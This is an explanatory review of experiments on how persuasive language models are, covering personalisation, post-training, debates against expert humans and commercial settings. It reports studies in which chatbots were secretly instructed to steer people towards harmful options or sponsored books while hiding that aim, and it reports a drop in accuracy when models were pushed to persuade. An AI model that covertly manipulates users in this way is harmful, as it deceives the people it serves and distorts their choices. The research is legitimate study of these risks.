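In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

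Compared with debates between two people who had no personal data, GPT-4 with the data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (P < 0.01). GPT-4 without the data raised them by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.30). *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported similar results from 820 people and concluded that language models exploit personal information effectively.

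That conclusion doesn't follow, because finding that one effect is significant and another isn't doesn't test the difference between them. Suppose one message moves opinions by 5 points and another by 4, each with a standard error of 2.5. The first effect is significant (P = 0.046) and the second is not (P = 0.11). But the difference is only 1 point, and its standard error is √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5, so there is no evidence that the first message works better.

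The right test compares GPT-4 with the data directly against GPT-4 without it. The ratio of the two odds is 1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487, a gain of 48.7%. The 2025 article reported P = 0.04 for this comparison and stated that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the non-personalised version, but that P value was a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) give the correct value as 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.9% to +127.6% for the gain, and replace the claim with a statement that the comparison can't establish an advantage for personalisation.

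The correction affects the wording more than the evidence, since 0.04 and 0.07 are not very different. The best estimate is still a considerable gain. If participants were compared in pairs, one from each version of GPT-4, the personalised version would win about 60% of the pairs that did not tie. But with 150 debates per condition, the experiment was too small to tell a large gain from none. GPT-4 also received an instruction to use the data to argue more convincingly, which could itself explain part of any gain.

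### Single messages against conversations

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two larger experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message based on about a dozen facts, including the person's religion, income, occupation and party
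- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions that led people to find their own reasons for changing their minds

A control group read or chatted about board games. The four approaches mostly moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither personal data alone nor personal data combined with conversation clearly beat the single generic message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest approach. The British study that Simon describes, however, found a clear advantage for conversation.

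Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points between the approaches. That is precise for this kind of research, but 1.5 points is a large share of an effect of 2.5 to 4 points. If tailoring made a message a quarter more effective, the experiments would probably have missed it.

One reason for the small differences may be that the generic and tailored messages made largely the same arguments in different words. The researchers found this when they had a model summarise the main argument of each message. They had also told GPT-4 not to mention the person's characteristics explicitly. In the debates, Salvi and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4's language hardly changed when it had personal data.

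### A secret experiment on Reddit

Participants in all these studies knew they were in an experiment. To avoid this, researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalised replies on users of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum without asking them. People post opinions there and invite counterarguments. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract, reports that the researchers' accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

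For the personalised replies, the system worked in several steps:

1. A language model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
2. Other models drafted 16 replies using the post and the inferred profile.
3. A further model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament.
4. An account that appeared to belong to a person posted the winner, usually after about a quarter of an hour.

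The generic replies went through the same process without the profile. They earned a delta 16.8% of the time, while personalised replies earned one 18.0% of the time and ordinary users' replies 2.7%. The 1.2-point difference between generic and personalised replies is weak evidence about the effect of personalisation, because with about 160 posts in each group, its 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to +10 points. The researchers also discarded the 583 posts that were later deleted, which could have biased the comparison if one kind of reply led to more deletions.

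The inferred profile therefore explains little of the system's large advantage over ordinary users. Selection may explain some of it, since the system posted the best of 16 drafts while most people write one. Even the generic replies were partly personal, because they responded to a post in which the author had set out an opinion and the reasons for it. That information is probably more useful for changing someone's mind than an estimate of their age.

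The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked every reply before it was posted. But the forum's users had not consented to the experiment or the profiling, and the researchers planned to tell them only afterwards. The researchers later abandoned the study without publishing a full paper. Users were not told who was writing the replies or why, so the influence was hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense. It is hard to judge from the abstract whether it also exploited weaknesses in how people make decisions.

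### Hidden heart-rate data

A device can collect data that people could not easily report. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while they talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo. Each person had four conversations in which the chatbot argued against their opinion. In two of them, it received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The researchers told participants about this only after the second conversation.

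Before participants were told, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale (3.75 versus 2.33). Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the measurements (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved at least one point towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

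These are the largest gains from personal data in any of the experiments, and probably the least certain. With 24 people, usually only large measured effects are statistically significant, so the true effect may be much smaller. The model also received either both the measurements and the instructions to adapt, or neither. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions, and 2.8% when it had only the measurements.

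The chatbot might have been just as persuasive with someone else's heartbeat data. Its replies contained a question mark 67.9% of the time when it had the user's measurements and 91.9% when it did not, so it asked fewer questions and made more statements when it had them. If people generally find that style more convincing, the benefit did not come from tailoring the replies to the user. A better control would give the model the same instructions and another participant's measurements.

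After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the advantage in ratings fell to 0.33 points, which was not statistically significant. This contrasts with the pop-up warnings in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. But participants were always told halfway through, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the drop. There was also no clear sign that telling them reduced the effect on their opinions. One participant who knew about the sensing still couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it.

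| Experiment | Personal data | Outcome | Generic comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, trip to Rome | One personality trait | Rating, 1 to 7 | One of five simple ads | +0.43 |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | One personality trait | Rating, 1 to 7 | One of five simple ads | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Rating, 1 to 5 | None | Not measured |
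| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | Support for a policy | GPT-4's message without the facts | −1.37 pp (not significant) |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, first experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of a ten-cent bonus | Post without the profile | None detected |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, second experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of a ten-cent bonus | Post without the profile | +2.6 pp (human and model posts combined) |
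| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Odds of greater agreement | GPT-4 without the facts | +48.7% (not significant) |
| Argyle and colleagues | About a dozen facts | Policy attitudes | GPT-4's message without the facts | None detected |
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Five inferred characteristics | Share of replies that changed a view | Reply based on the post alone | +1.2 pp (not significant) |
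| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Opinion, 1 to 7 | Chatbot without measurements or instructions to adapt | +0.57 |

### Finding a message persuasive and being persuaded

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. In ads, tailoring showed its clearest gains in ratings and hypothetical spending, while most experiments on opinions or donations found little or no effect. Ratings may favour tailored messages because readers can recognise that a message suits them and rate it higher for that. The sleepless woman, for example, might find a letter about her new job and her late coffee very persuasive without giving up the coffee.

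Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size leaves over 80% of the variation unexplained. They also calculate that perfect matching, compared with a typical mismatch, would bring an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 readers past the midpoint of the rating scale, and they count these readers as persuaded. But a reader can think an ad makes a good case and keep the same opinion, as one of the headset study's participants said of the chatbot's arguments.

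Ratings can also miss an effect. In the second donation experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost identically (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), although the tailored posts seemed to raise slightly more money. The choice of outcome can't explain everything, because Salvi and colleagues measured opinions and their best estimate is a large gain.

### The cost of a wrong guess

If a message based on a correct guess about a person does better than the generic message by g, and one based on a wrong guess does worse by l, tailoring helps on average only when the share of correct guesses is above l / (g + l). In the second donation experiment, g was 2.6 points and l was 0.1 for posts by people and the model combined, so a system would need to guess correctly only about 4% of the time. Judged by readers' ratings of the model's posts, however, tailoring would never help, because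 a correct profile added nothing and a wrong one lowered the rating from 4.94 to 4.55.

The wrong profile also reduced likes for GPT-4.5's posts in both experiments, but it did not clearly reduce donations to them compared with generic posts. It did less harm to posts written by people, perhaps because GPT-4.5 relied on the profile more heavily than the human writers did.

These tests probably exaggerate the usual penalty for a wrong profile. A wrong profile in the donation experiments was wrong in every respect, so an older, religious, conservative man would see a post written for a young, non-religious, liberal woman. A real system is more likely to get one or two characteristics wrong. It can also correct itself during a conversation, as the chatbot did when the sleepless woman told it that giving up coffee hadn't helped. None of these experiments tested whether a user's replies would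 correct a chatbot that had been given false information.

The wrongly tailored messages also show whether a gain comes from matching the message to the reader. On digital privacy, GPT-4's correctly tailored messages raised support by 8.02 points, its wrongly tailored ones by 8.03, and its generic ones by 6.37. If the tailored messages' small advantage over the generic ones was real, it came from something other than the match with the reader. Experiments that compare only tailored and generic messages can't rule out such other causes.

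### Better data and better generic messages

Psychologists Teeny and Matz argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected to find no effect from personalisation, because they used simple demographic facts instead of richer psychological ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answer in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that facts such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns have access to these facts. They agree that personalisation may work with richer data or other methods.

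Both sides could be right, since personality may matter more when a message advertises a holiday and political party more when it argues for a policy. But the experiments with personality data also used ratings and a generic comparison that was easier to beat, so nobody can tell from them which difference produced the gain. Finding out would take an experiment that gave one model both kinds of data and measured the same outcome.

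Almost all the data in these studies describes categories that include millions of people. The donation posts were written for 24 groups, not individuals, which is closer to targeting than to per-user generation. Only the heart-rate study gave the model information in advance that was as specific as the sleepless woman's new job or her dislike of pills. In the debates and on Reddit, both the personalized and generic versions responded to what the person had just written.

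The quality of the generic message matters as much as the data. GPT-4's generic message was much harder to beat when the researchers asked for the most persuasive one it could write than when they asked for a short ad. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), participants chose between ads by a language model and ads by human experts. They preferred the model's ads 51.1% of the time when both were tailored to personality, and 59.1% when both used general appeals such as authority or scarcity. The tailored ads had no generic version, and the two experiments differed in other ways, so these results don't measure how much personalisation helps. They do show that a model can beat human experts without any information about the reader.

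### Old models and new ones

The 2024 papers tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and their results are best read as describing those models. Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT only one trait per person because in pretests it handled a full profile badly, mentioning the traits one after another instead of combining them. Newer models may well combine traits better. Hackenburg and Margetts suggested at the time that their results might be a lower bound.

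The newest model in the table is GPT-4.5, from February 2025, and the 2026 headset study used an older one, so these experiments don't show that current models can't use personal data to persuade. But a model that understands readers better may also write better generic messages, and the gain from personalisation grows only if its tailored messages improve faster than its generic ones.

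## Why language models persuade without knowing the person

Most of the experiments with personal data were too small to distinguish a modest gain from none. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test that also measured what else makes a model persuasive. This is the British study in *Science* that Simon discusses. It collected 76,977 responses to conversations with 19 models on 707 political issues.

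Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effects are the differences between the two groups, in points on the scale.

### Size, training, instructions and personal data

The researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same training in conversation to isolate the effect of size. Across all the models they tested, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added 1.59 points to its persuasiveness. Yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were about the same size. The likely cause is post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from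 a large body of text. OpenAI does not disclose its methods, so nobody outside the company can tell which change was responsible.

The researchers therefore did their own post-training. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect. Adding a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change the participant's opinion, worked better. At each turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most, which added 2.32 points for open models. The method combines generation with selection, since one model writes the replies and another ranks them.

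Each conversation also used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The most persuasive prompt had the model focus on facts and evidence, and it beat a plain "Be as persuasive as you can" by 2.29 points. Prompts that had the model appeal to moral values, or encourage people to talk about their own experiences, did worse than the plain prompt.

The models used personal data in one of three ways. Some received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. Others had trained on conversations labelled with those details and nine more facts, such as age and party. In the third version, the reward model used all these details to choose replies. On average, personal data increased persuasion by 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version increased it by more than 1 point.

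| Change | Compared with | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 | GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 | 41% |
| Reward model, open models | The same models without it | 2.32 | 32% |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | Plain prompt | 2.29 | 27% |
| Ten times the computing power | A current leading model (predicted) | 1.59 | 15% |
| Reward model, commercial models | The same models without it | 0.63 | 6% |
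| Personal data | The same systems without it | 0.43 | 5% |

According to the study's summary, post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. But the 51% is a best case, and on commercial models the reward model added hardly more than personal data did. The finding that personal data adds little is better supported, because it held for all three methods.

It also answers part of Teeny and Matz's complaint about simple demographic facts, because the models were given people's own reasons for their opinions. But everyone in this comparison had a conversation, so even a model without that data could pick up a person's objections from their replies. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having those objections in advance, which might be greater for an advertisement that doesn't involve a conversation.

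### Champion debaters against a faster writer

The most persuasive settings tended to produce the most fact-checkable claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, however, and a prompt that adds facts may also change a model's tone or confidence.

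A later series of experiments came closer to testing the cause. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a model or a person. The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and earned bonuses for persuading people.

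The models moved opinions by about 12.9 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. Most of the canvassers had already held thousands of such conversations. No individual debater or online worker was reliably more persuasive than the models.

Then 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

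The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This is strong evidence that the advantage came from how much the models could write. The researchers limited speed and length together, so the result doesn't separate their effects. People also rated the constrained AI as less understanding and less enjoyable to talk to, although its ratings fell most for strength of argument and how much people felt they had learned.

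The result may not carry over to speech, because the human persuaders had to type every message and could not paste in prepared text. Speaking at a typical 150 words a minute, a debater could have said about 240 words in the time it took to type 54.

Claude Opus 4.6 also persuaded people to donate more money than human canvassers did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

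Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

### How volume could replace a profile

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little. A long list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

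If long lists work because one of the claims happens to suit the reader, a model can make up for not knowing the reader by saying more. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being one that sways her. The chance that at least one of n claims does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. If a profile doubled each claim's chance to 10%, 12 claims would succeed 72% of the time, still less often than 37 claims chosen without any knowledge of her. The profile would add 26 percentage points to the short list but only 13 to the long one. Personal data would then matter most where space is short, as in an advertisement.

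These numbers are invented, and this cannot be the main reason personal data helped only slightly in the *Science* study. The average conversation contained only 5.6 claims, so the models had plenty of room to choose better ones. It seems more likely that they couldn't tell from people's stated reasons which claims would persuade them.

The amount of information a model gives also explains changes in opinion better than it explains actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The prompt that told models to give information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, raising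 signing by 16.2 points. The best prompt for getting signatures combined all the strategies, including emotional appeals and making a concrete plan to act, and raised signing by 23.7 points.

The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. This is weak evidence by itself, because with eight strategies only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that the two effects differ: opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. A seller trying to get a half-interested reader to buy may therefore need something other than a long list of facts.

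### Campaign advertisements and older comparisons

Models also outperformed real campaign advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 participants. Conversations with the models raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. They raised the share who opposed a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The researchers based that estimate on an earlier study because a technical fault had left the advertisement blank.

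The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words over seven turns. The comparison is useful to a campaign choosing between the two, but it doesn't separate the effect of the arguments' quality from the effects of their number, the time spent and the chance to reply.

Chen, Kalla and Le also tested the *Science* study's prompt, which tells the model to supply information, and found no overall benefit. With GPT-4.1, the prompt cut the persuasive effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. So asking for more facts does not reliably make a model more persuasive, even if the number of claims explains much of the difference between a model and a person typing.

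An earlier summary of the evidence, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (g = 0.02). The results varied a great deal between studies.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The search ended in May 2025, the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages. A model that writes one short message can't benefit from its speed. The models were also compared with everything from ordinary people to professionally made campaign material, so an average difference of zero doesn't describe any particular comparison.

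### When information becomes manipulation

Persuading people with facts sounds like the opposite of manipulation, and Stafford treats it as mostly good news in *Language models are persuasive*. But he warns of an arms race in which each side looks for convenient facts and invents those it can't find.

The *Science* study found signs of this problem even though no one had asked the models to lie. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, as rated by a model whose scores agreed well with professional fact-checkers' scores. But the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when its prompt asked for facts. The reward model that made open models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate.

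The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30.0% of them would be inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. The user would also hear over three times as many accurate claims, so she could learn more while also being misled more.

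The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they gave it the ordinary prompt asking for facts. But people were poor at noticing falsehoods. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

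Such errors can count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, but not under Susser and colleagues', which requires intention. A company comes close to meeting that requirement if it tunes a chatbot for persuasion, learns that the chatbot has become less accurate and releases it anyway.

A chatbot can also manipulate with true claims. Suppose it gives our sleepless woman twenty correct facts in favour of magnesium tablets and leaves out every study that found no benefit. She knows to look for the other side if it presents itself as the manufacturer's sales assistant, but if it presents itself as a neutral adviser, the selection hides its aim. If the facts persuade her only because twenty seems like a lot, the chatbot is exploiting a mental shortcut, even though she could check each one.

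*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of giving a language model a hidden aim. 233 participants discussed invented choices with GPT-4o, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral version of the model tried to help. A manipulative version secretly earned points for steering people to a harmful option, and a third version had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

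In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative version and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios the figures were about 61% and 28%, although the paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%. The list of tactics did not increase harmful switches. Most people still found the manipulative versions helpful.

All three versions had the participant's personality scores, so personal data alone can't explain the difference. Their different aims are the most obvious explanation, but the manipulative versions also had instructions to reason about the participant's vulnerabilities. Testing each aim with and without the scores would show whether a profile makes a model with a bad aim more dangerous. The products were also imaginary, and people might be more careful with their own money.

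### Why the effects may be smaller outside experiments

The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers ran much of this work, is still uncertain how much impact persuasive AI has outside experiments. The most obvious obstacle there is getting people's attention. Participants in these studies had agreed to talk to someone, usually for pay, while a campaign has to find people willing to argue with its chatbot.

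Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. When they offered people a dollar to take part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that a video keeps only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave, and that a chatbot keeps all of its own. With the experts' median of 14%, a video's lasting effect rises from 0.05 to 0.7 percentage points. At five cents per viewing, the video would then cost about $7 per persuaded voter (0.05 / 0.007), far less than the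 chatbot.

Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that influence depends on how many people a message reaches as well as on how persuasive it is. This is a good reason to doubt that a campaign could swing an election with its own chatbot, but it is less reassuring about companies whose chatbots people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and the companies that run these chatbots don't have to buy users' attention.

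Competing messages are another obstacle to persuasion. According to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on two of the 2025 studies, models improved opinions of well-known national candidates only among people who had opposed them, and had the least effect in the highly polarised United States. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, note that industries already specialise in persuasion, so models may add little.

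But many decisions have no organised opposition; nobody is campaigning to stop the sleepless woman from buying tablets, for example. Jones and Bergen also consider that people may come to treat chatbots as trusted assistants and defer to them. Even when both sides of a contest have a model, the company that supplies the model can decide which positions it will argue for.

Finally, any effects outside the laboratory would be hard to detect. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week, but that testing whether the effects of repeated exposure to partisan media add up would take an unrealistic number of people. Chatbot studies face a similar problem. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half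 a point. Measuring opinions beforehand would reduce that number, but few studies of people's ordinary chatbot use could come close to it. The lack of visible effects is therefore evidence against very large shifts in public opinion, but only weak evidence against small ones.

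## Selection and generation in the same experiment

Comparing a long chat with a half-minute video does little to explain why the chat persuades more. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a fairer test by having people choose from the same catalogue through either a search page or a chatbot. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the debates with GPT-4.

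### Five ways to sell a book

The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, all taken from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. The software marked a random fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so a person who chose at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. There were five conditions:

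- **Search with placement:** a search page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat with placement:** a chatbot showed five books per request, with the sponsored one first. Each book had its ordinary catalogue description.
- **Chat with persuasion:** the chatbot wrote the descriptions itself, with instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never reveal this.
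- **Labelled persuasion:** the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books.
- **Subtle persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade without raising suspicion and to keep all the descriptions about equally long.

Each chat used one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results did not differ significantly between models.

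| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Correct detection | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 pp (not significant) |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 pp |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 pp |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 pp |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | −5.2 pp |

### Format, text and personal fit

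The persuasive chatbot beat the search page by 38.8 percentage points. Replacing the search page with a chat that showed the same kind of catalogue text added 4.4 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −3.9 to 12.7). Replacing the catalogue text with the model's sales pitch added the other 34.4 (25.4 to 43.3).

The first step isolates the effect of conversation, but only with a chatbot that isn't promoting anything. Being able to reply to a reader may matter much more when the chatbot is arguing for something. The experiment can't show whether it does, because nobody saw the persuasive descriptions on a search page. If the descriptions had worked just as well there, conversation would explain none of the 34.4 points.

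The second step changed the objective and the text together. Testing a chatbot that wrote its own descriptions without favouring any book would have separated their effects. Such a chatbot probably would not have sold many more sponsored books than the catalogue text did, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and honest descriptions would not systematically favour them. The objective was therefore probably necessary for the effect, and the text was the means of achieving it.

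Selection was weaker in this experiment than it is on a real platform. A shop can promote products that a customer is likely to want, or fill the whole first page with sponsored ones. Here the software promoted books at random, and only a fifth of the books on show were sponsored. People using the search page chose sponsored books 22.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance, so the finding that persuasion "nearly triples" sponsored choices is relative to a search page with no detectable effect on them. Random sponsorship also handicapped the chatbot, as the researchers point out. A real advertiser could combine the same sales pitch with a book that suited the reader.

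No condition used persuasive text that wasn't fitted to the reader, so the experiment doesn't measure how much personalisation adds to persuasion. The chatbots had no profile of the reader, but all of them could use what she said in the chat. To find out how they used it, Salvi and colleagues had three language models check every book description for eleven sales tactics, and counted a tactic as present only if all three found it.

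In the main persuasion condition, the chatbot linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often than it did other books. It added caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. False praise was rare, at 3 points, but the chatbot often made claims about a sponsored book's reputation that could not be confirmed from the catalogue (43 points).

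The researchers then estimated how closely each tactic was associated with choosing a sponsored book. They compared chats that used a tactic in a completely one-sided way with chats that used it evenly:

| Tactic | Associated increase in sponsored choices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats about rival books | 20.9 pp | 10.9 to 31.0 |
| Flat descriptions of rival books | 18.9 pp | 7.7 to 30.0 |
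| Linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes | 11.8 pp | 3.8 to 19.8 |

If these associations were causal, personalisation would explain about 0.65 × 11.8 = 7.7 of the 34.4 points, and caveats about 0.55 × 20.9 = 11.5. But the researchers did not randomise either tactic. Suppose a reader asks for sea stories and the book randomly chosen for sponsorship is an excellent one. The chatbot can easily link it to her tastes, but she might have chosen it anyway. Similarly, a chatbot has more to warn about when the rival books fit her request badly. The intervals also overlap too much to rank the tactics with confidence.

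The subtle chatbots used every tactic less. The gap for personalisation fell from 65 to 33 points, and the gap for flat descriptions fell from 42 to 8. Sponsored choices fell by 20.5 points but stayed 13.8 points higher than in the chat with catalogue text. Changes in tactics accounted statistically for 57% of this fall. The labelled and subtle conditions ran in February 2026, about three weeks after the others, so comparisons with the main persuasion condition aren't strictly randomised. Differences in who signed up are unlikely to explain a 20-point fall but could affect smaller gaps.

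### Who noticed, and who kept the book

After choosing, participants said whether the recommendations had seemed biased and, if so, towards which books. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. In the main persuasion condition, only 22.3% reported any bias, but the books they named were sponsored 80.1% of the time. With the subtle chatbot, 14.6% reported bias, which is not clearly different from the roughly 11% in the two placement conditions.

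Participants could then keep their book or trade it for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. That may be right, but every book came from a list of favourites, so readers whom the chatbot steered to a different book still got a well-liked one. Most people in every condition also took the dollar, even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. They may not have cared much which book they chose, and persuasion is probably easier when so little is at stake.

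The researchers then told participants the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. In the main persuasion condition, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book, or about one in six, now took the dollar. On the search page, 10 of about 133 did. A few people in each group switched the other way, so the net changes in the table are smaller. Most people stood by a choice the chatbot had influenced, but a substantial minority did not want the book once they knew.

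The main persuasion condition meets most definitions of manipulation even though the chatbot seldom lied. It posed as a neutral shopping assistant, hid its aim and gave readers a slanted picture of the alternatives. But it is harder to show that the outcome harmed readers, because at worst they ended up with a different popular novel.

### The same chatbot with a different aim

Choosing a fund can do more obvious harm. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two providers of the same imaginary index fund. One charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller percentage at the end. If an investor pays in x each period, a provider with purchase fee β and final fee α returns

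(x − β) × (1 − α) × growth of the index

The growth is the same for both providers, so one of them is better whatever the market does. Suppose provider A charges 1 per purchase and 5% at the end, while provider B charges 3 and 2%. B is better for someone who pays in 100, because it leaves 97 × 0.98 = 95.06 before growth, while A leaves 99 × 0.95 = 94.05. For someone who pays in 50, A is better, with 46.55 against 46.06. Few people would see this at a glance, so advice is valuable.

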